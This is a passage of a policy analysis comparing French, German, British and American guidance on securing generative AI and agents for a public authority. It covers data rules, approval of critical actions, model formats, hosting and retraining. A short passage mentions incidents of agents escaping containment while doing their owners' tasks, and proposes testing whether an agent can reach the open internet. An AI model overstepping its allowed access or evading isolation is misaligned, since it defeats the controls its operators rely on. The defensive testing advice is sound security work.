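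Strubel draws a similar conclusion for the French state. Up to 50,000 new flaws appear worldwide each year, and he considers it an illusion that anyone could fix every one immediately. He wants fewer applications to maintain and systems that can tolerate a flaw for a while. This is a reason for the authority not to add a second or third assistant just because another department asks for one.

German agencies now also advise using AI for defence. The BfV called AI an "indispensable component of modern defense strategies". In its annual report, BSI criticised companies that had not used AI to search for their own vulnerabilities before attackers did, according to HotNews.ro. This goes further than ANSSI's 2024 guide, which is about securing AI systems. Following this advice would also give the authority another system to secure, because a scanner that can read all the authority's source code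 and configuration files would be valuable to an intruder.

The incidents with escaped agents raise a problem that neither agency's main AI guide was written to address. ANSSI's isolation measures assume that an attacker gets into an AI system and tries to reach other systems from there. An agent could make the same attempt while carrying out its owner's task. The same barriers help in both cases, but only if they work against a system that looks for gaps. Before testing an agent, the authority should therefore give a security tester the agent's account and ask them to try to reach the open internet from it.

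## How strict the instructions are compared with British and American guidance

French, German, British and American agencies give much of the same advice about access rights, suppliers and automatic actions, but some word it more firmly than others. ANSSI forbids certain practices outright, while British and American agencies more often describe a good result and let the organisation decide how to reach it. A fair comparison has to consider the exact wording, the intended readers and whether anyone checks compliance.

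### The British, American and international texts

Four publications matter most here:

- *November 2023.* NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* covers the design, development, deployment and operation of any system that uses machine learning. It carries the names of 23 agencies from 18 countries. ANSSI and BSI both signed it, and both appear in the list of signatories that the NCSC published.
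- *April 2024.* NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands the parts of the 2023 guidelines on deployment and operation. American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies wrote it. ANSSI published its own guide two weeks later.
- *January 2025.* The British government published a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity with thirteen principles. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, took it as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and the European standard EN 304 223 grew out of that work.
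- *May 2026.* American, British and other agencies issued guidance on adopting agents. ANSSI and BSI had no detailed guidance of their own on agents at the time.

NCSC and CISA write their guidelines mainly for "providers", which include any public authority that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If the authority obtains its assistant this way, it would be a provider and therefore an intended reader, even if a contractor built the assistant. It would then owe its employees and residents the care that the guidelines expect of providers.

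The NSA and its partners address organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, and state that their advice does not apply to those using a system deployed by others. The NSA meant it for owners of national security systems and for defence companies, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The authority could follow the advice if it installed a model on its own servers, but not if it rented a finished service. ANSSI covers both cases and wrote R34 and R35 for customers of outside services.

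The British government commissioned the security architect John Sotiropoulos to write a guide to its code, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. One of his examples, a local council whose chatbot gives guidance on planning applications and handles them, is close to the authority's own project. He stresses that his examples are not exhaustive and that an organisation can meet the code with other solutions. Even "regularly" can mean anything from continuous or daily checks to annual ones, depending on the risk. By comparison, ANSSI suggests a monthly review of the access rights of office AI tools.

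Sotiropoulos's guide does not cover how to verify compliance, because standards bodies have a separate process for that. An authority can still use the guide to plan its own tests, and could also name EN 304 223 in a tender, since suppliers can respond more easily to a recognised standard than to a general request for "secure AI".

### How strong the French wording is

The English version of ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2024) is a courtesy translation, so the French wording determines how strict each recommendation is. Most measures are "recommandé" (recommended). Four are "fortement recommandé" (strongly recommended): R18 on training data, R21 on retraining, R27 on outside inputs and R31 on generated code. Others use "doit" (must). Only R34, on sensitive data in public tools, uses "obligatoire" (mandatory).

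In the notice on the first page of the French version, ANSSI writes that, unless a regulation provides otherwise, the recommendations "n'ont pas de caractère normatif", meaning that they are not binding rules. R34 is therefore mandatory only for organisations that want to claim they follow the guide. The English translation lacks the sentence saying that the recommendations are not binding.

Several other passages differ between the two versions:

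| Subject | French original | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data in queries (R34) | "obligatoire" never to include it | "essential never to include" it |
| Services meant in the text before R34 | "grand public" (consumer) services | third-party services in general |
| Critical actions (R9) | "impact direct sur des personnes" (direct impact on people) | "physical impact on humans" |
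| SecNumCloud hosting (R14) | "privilégier" (favour) such an offer | such an offer should "be used" |

The difference in R9 matters most to the authority. A letter refusing a benefit affects a resident directly but not physically. A reader of the English version could conclude that the assistant may send such letters by itself. In the French version, such a letter matches one of ANSSI's examples of a critical action, so the authority has good grounds to put every reply that affects a resident's rights on its list.

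R34 does not contain the word "consumer", so its ban can be read as covering business services too. ANSSI justifies the ban by the customer's lack of control over the service, which a business contract does not remove. A French company could still argue that its contract with an AI provider is exempt because the text before R34 concerns consumer services, but that argument is weak, and the company would at least have to explain why it trusts the provider.

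A recommendation's title can also be stricter than its text. The title of R21 begins with "Proscrire" (prohibit), but in the text ANSSI only strongly recommends against retraining in production. The titles of R9 and R34 also begin with "Proscrire", and their text is equally firm. An auditor who relied on the titles alone would therefore record one prohibition too many.

### Five questions and the answers

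The table classifies each answer as a prohibition, a strong recommendation, advice or silence. Silence means the agencies do not answer the question, though they may cover a related point.

| Question | ANSSI | NCSC and CISA, 2023 | NSA and partners, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May staff enter sensitive data in public tools? | Prohibition: "obligatoire de ne jamais" (mandatory never to) | Advice: have users "log in and confirm" before they send it | Silence |
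| May the system act without approval? | Prohibition for critical actions; strong recommendation to limit or prohibit actions triggered by outside inputs | Advice: "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions" | Advice, for security automation only: a human in the loop "where needed" |
| Which model file formats may it use? | Prohibition of pickle, "à proscrire" (to be forbidden); advice to use formats such as safetensors | Silence on formats; advice to treat outside models as "untrusted third-party code" | Silence on permitted formats; safetensors appears only as an example |
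| Where should the system run? | Advice: favour SecNumCloud in a public cloud in three cases | Advice: a choice "appropriate to your requirements" | Silence on the choice of host |
| May it retrain in production? | Strong recommendation not to | Advice: "appropriate checks and sanitisation" of the data | Silence; advice to "run a full evaluation" of new versions |

The ANSSI column contains three prohibitions, and the other two contain none. NCSC and CISA use "appropriate" in three of their five answers, describe what a well-run organisation does ("you apply", "you assess") and rarely write "must". But the table alone makes the British and American agencies look more lenient than they are.

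**Sensitive data.** NCSC and CISA give the example of an application that sends data to an outside interface. They do not discuss employees who open a chatbot in a browser. If the authority built such an application, a clerk who clicked "confirm" before sending a resident's letter to a translation service would follow the example but could still breach R34. Approval fatigue could also lead clerks to click without checking.

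**Approval.** The NSA's phrase about a human in the loop refers to using AI to detect and respond to cyberattacks more efficiently, so it does not address whether the authority's assistant may send a letter. The May 2026 guidance is more useful here. Its signatories ideally want agents to handle only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, as Biometric Update reported. In one respect that is stricter than R9, because ANSSI would let an AI system prepare a bank transfer if a person approved it, whereas the 2026 guidance would ideally keep agents away from the task. The 2026 guidance is still advice, and an organisation can decide that its own case justifies allowing more.

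**File formats.** NCSC and CISA suggest treating every outside model as untrusted code. This protects against more than ANSSI's ban on pickle does, because it also covers scripts that come with a model in a safe format. The NSA and its partners are as blunt as ANSSI: "Do not run models right away in the enterprise environment." They want specialists to inspect each model in a secure development zone first. ANSSI's ban needs only a filter that rejects a file type, while the inspection needs a separate environment and specialist knowledge. A small authority can apply the ban within a day but may have to hire outside specialists for the inspection.

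On hosting, ANSSI only advises, but it names a scheme with published requirements. The NSA and its partners assume that the organisation has already chosen its own premises or a private cloud, and concentrate on protecting what runs there. They want two authorised people to control access to the model's parameters, and encryption keys to be kept in a hardware security module, a device for storing keys safely. ANSSI asks for approval of privileged operations but does not call for either measure. The American advice is therefore stricter on model theft, which suits readers in defence, but covers less about whose laws apply to the host.

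**Retraining.** NCSC and CISA accept that a model may learn continuously from its users if the organisation checks the data. They also advise providers to treat major changes to a model, its data or its prompts like new versions. The NSA and its partners want a full evaluation before an updated model goes back into service. A model that learned from every conversation would change too often to be fully evaluated, so following the NSA's advice would have much the same effect as R21.

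The 2023 guidelines are strictest on suppliers. NCSC and CISA want providers to make the most secure setting the default, to tell customers about risks that the provider cannot remove, and to supply good audit logs at no extra charge. They also want providers to let customers preview model changes and to offer versioned interfaces. ANSSI's guide is mainly for organisations that run or use a system and contains no comparable list. The authority could copy the British and American points into a contract almost word for word. Advance access to a new model, for instance, would let it repeat its test with the invented personnel file before the change reached 2,000 employees.

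### BSI's three kinds of text

BSI's publications don't fit into one column of the table because they serve different purposes. Its paper on generative AI, by Alt and colleagues, informs organisations about risks. Its checklist guides developers and IT managers through measures against evasion attacks. AIC4 contains criteria that an auditor can use to examine a provider.

Across the first two, BSI's answers to the five questions are these:

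| Question | BSI's answer | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Employers should set binding rules on inputs and enforce them by blocking services; no list of forbidden data | Strong recommendation to employers, no general ban |
| Approval | People should check critical output; the model should have minimal action privileges | Recommendation |
| File formats | Avoid pickle where possible | Recommendation with room for exceptions |
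| Hosting | Ask suppliers which forms of deployment they offer | No preferred host |
| Retraining | Beware of false ratings; use trained, trustworthy people to rate answers | Recommendation, no ban |

BSI's wording is closer to the British and American style than to ANSSI's. Alt and colleagues forbid almost nothing, so an organisation has to turn their advice into rules itself. ANSSI's R34 is already a rule, which the organisation only has to copy into its staff policy.

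AIC4 complicates the comparison because mildly worded requirements that are audited can have more effect than strict ones that are not. No authority regularly checks whether French organisations follow R6 or R34, whereas a provider that chooses AIC4 has to show its processes to an auditor, who reports every deviation to customers. But AIC4 does not cover what a customer's own employees may type, whether a person approves a letter or which file types its developers download, so an authority that relied on AIC4 alone would have no rules for itself.

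### What French practitioners had to add

Specific recommendations can still be hard to carry out. In 2026 Campus Cyber published a guide that proposes measures for each of ANSSI's 35 recommendations. Its working group included people from BNP Paribas, EDF, Renault, La Poste and Airbus, as well as security consultancies. The French government funded the project.

Campus Cyber considers ANSSI's text exhaustive for six recommendations and mostly repeats it: risk analysis (R2), secure development (R5), the internet gateway (R13), connections to other applications (R26), logging (R29) and public services (R33). Most of these cover familiar IT security subjects, where ANSSI could draw on its older guides. Practitioners needed more help with the parts that are specific to AI or expensive.

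Some additions turn a rule into something an organisation can enforce:

- *Model formats (R6).* Keep a list of permitted formats, and scan models to find any that are not on it. Without the scan, nobody would notice a pickle file that a developer had copied from a USB stick.
- *Sensitive data (R34).* Block public AI tools with a web filter and offer a similar model in-house. ANSSI forbids the practice but does not say what employees should use instead.
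- *Critical code (R31).* Give developers a personal "AI licence" only after training and with the approval of the head of information security, and withhold it from those who work on critical projects.
- *Generated code (R30).* If an AI tool reviews the code, use a different model from the one that wrote it.
- *Access rights (R35).* Treat the AI system like a privileged user. When one AI passes a task to another, pass on the access token of the employee who started it, so that neither AI can open more than that employee can.

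The last point is relevant to agents, although Campus Cyber states that its guide does not cover them. It also specifies whose rights should apply when no person is directly involved in a step, which ANSSI left open.

ANSSI defines no levels of trust for outside libraries and data (R3 and R4). Campus Cyber fills part of this gap with an annex that lists checks on 12 subjects, such as the origin, integrity and licence of data, and links most of them to international standards. The authority could use the annex as a form for each new dataset, but the annex has no scores, so two employees might reach different conclusions about the same dataset.

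The Campus Cyber working group could not follow ANSSI's recommendation R12, which calls for separate systems and separate storage for training, deployment and production. All the contributors reported difficulty getting access to GPUs, and they said that separating systems within a corporate group was impossible because GPUs cost too much. They all also had trouble physically separating storage. Campus Cyber suggests logical separation of storage, renting GPU time in the cloud, and adding noise to confidential data. A regional authority with 2,000 staff probably cannot afford three sets of GPUs if a bank and an energy company cannot.

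This is a small group of volunteers, mostly from large companies and consultancies, so it does not show how common the problem is. It is still better evidence than the agencies offer, since none of them reports trying its own advice on a budget.

For four recommendations the guide contains a "mesure dégradée", a weaker fallback for organisations that cannot meet the full one:

| Recommendation | Fallback from Campus Cyber | Does it keep the purpose? |
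|---|---|---|
| R9, critical actions | A high-level committee gives approval | Only if it approves individual actions |
| R14, SecNumCloud | Several clouds, chosen by sensitivity, after checking the providers' security | Partly: foreign law may still apply |
| R16, dedicated GPUs | Separate GPUs virtually, or share them between models of equal confidentiality | Largely |
| R28, isolation | Containers, with the model in its own virtual machine behind a gateway | Largely |

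The fallback for R9 needs care because a committee that met once a month could not approve 600 letters a day. Managers would be tempted to let it approve the whole process once, and the system would then carry out critical actions without anyone reviewing them, which R9 forbids. The fallback for R16 is a smaller concession than it seems, because ANSSI already allows models with the same sensitivity and security needs to share GPUs.

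Even with these additions, 35 recommendations are many for an organisation that is just starting, and ANSSI does not rank them by urgency. In March 2026 Clusif, a French association of information security professionals, published *Sécurisation des usages de l'IA en organisation*, which selects first measures for three situations: a security manager new to an organisation with little experience of AI, a sudden spread of unapproved tools, and an emergency. Which measures the authority should take first depends on its situation. If employees already paste residents' letters into public chatbots, R34 is more urgent than any recommendation about training data.

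### Rules and principles in practice

Suppose a supplier delivers a search model for the authority's assistant only as a pickle file. An experienced team opens it on an isolated, offline computer, scans it, transfers the parameters to a safetensors file and deletes the original. This method is reasonably safe and follows what NCSC and CISA suggest in the 2023 guidelines, but the French rule R6, read literally, forbids opening the pickle file.

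A second authority receives the same file. It has no AI specialist, so an administrator runs an ordinary virus scan and opens the file on the laptop used to manage the servers, considering this an appropriate check. An auditor who disagreed would have to explain why, and the administrator could reply that the word "appropriate" leaves the decision to the organisation. Under R6, the auditor could settle the question by looking at the file type.

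The best argument for specific rules is that most organisations resemble the second authority. They have few specialists, and a rule lets them benefit from the judgement of people who know more. Specific rules are also quicker to check. An auditor could find out in an afternoon whether the authority blocks public chatbots, accepts pickle files and has a person approve payments. Deciding whether its restrictions are "appropriate" could take weeks, and the answer would depend on the auditor.

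Rules also help an employee refuse a manager. A developer who cites a published ban from the national agency is in a stronger position than one who says a shortcut seems unwise.

However, some rules become outdated faster than others. The ban on pickle will make sense as long as the format can run code, but the ban on automatically running generated code and a strict reading of R27 already fit badly with agents. Organisations that find one rule unworkable may start to doubt the others, including those that still protect them.

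The best argument for principles is that they still apply when the technology changes. Few organisations used agents when NCSC and CISA advised restricting the actions that AI components can trigger, but the advice applies to agents as written. Principles also suit a text that 23 agencies have to sign, because the same sentence has to work for a bank in Singapore and a ministry in Estonia. Such a text could not include a French cloud scheme.

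Guidance based on principles can also let agencies avoid uncomfortable answers. ANSSI names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as services that must not receive sensitive data. Their makers, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, are among the organisations that NCSC and CISA thank for contributing to the 2023 guidelines. That does not show that the companies influenced the wording, and the guidelines' wide scope is enough to explain why they name no products. But an authority that wants to know whether its staff may use a particular chatbot will find a direct answer only in the French text.

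The two styles do not divide purely along national lines. ANSSI signed the 2023 principles and published its detailed guide five months later, so it evidently saw the two as compatible. The NSA and its partners often give very specific instructions, and they link many measures to numbered goals in CISA's general list of security practices, which organisations can check their own measures against. The difference in style is greatest between ANSSI's guide and the international texts, which many governments had to agree on.

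Evidence of use exists for both styles, but it consists mostly of documents that build on other documents:

- *The 2023 guidelines.* ANSSI and its partners built the Paris risk analysis on them, and Sotiropoulos lists them among his references. In a model security policy for AI, Clusif (2025) has four consecutive headings on development: supply chain security, tracking and protecting assets, documenting data, models and prompts, and managing technical debt. The 2023 guidelines have the same four headings in the same order, so French practitioners probably used the international text as their outline.
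- *ANSSI's 2024 guide.* Campus Cyber wrote an entire implementation guide around it, and CERT-FR still pointed readers to it in 2026.

Principles seem to work well as the outline of a policy, and rules as the list of tasks that follows from it. No agency has published figures on how many organisations comply with either, or on whether those that do have fewer incidents, so the preference for one style over the other rests on argument.

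The authority should adopt the French version of ANSSI's wording as its default and allow written exceptions. Each exception should state which rule it departs from, what protects the authority instead, who accepted the risk and when the exception ends. The authority can use the 2023 principles to decide what to ask before anyone signs an exception. The exception for the pickle file could record the isolated computer, the scan and the conversion, and expire when the supplier releases its next version. An exception to R9 would need far stronger reasons, and the authority should not grant one for letters that decide on a resident's benefits.
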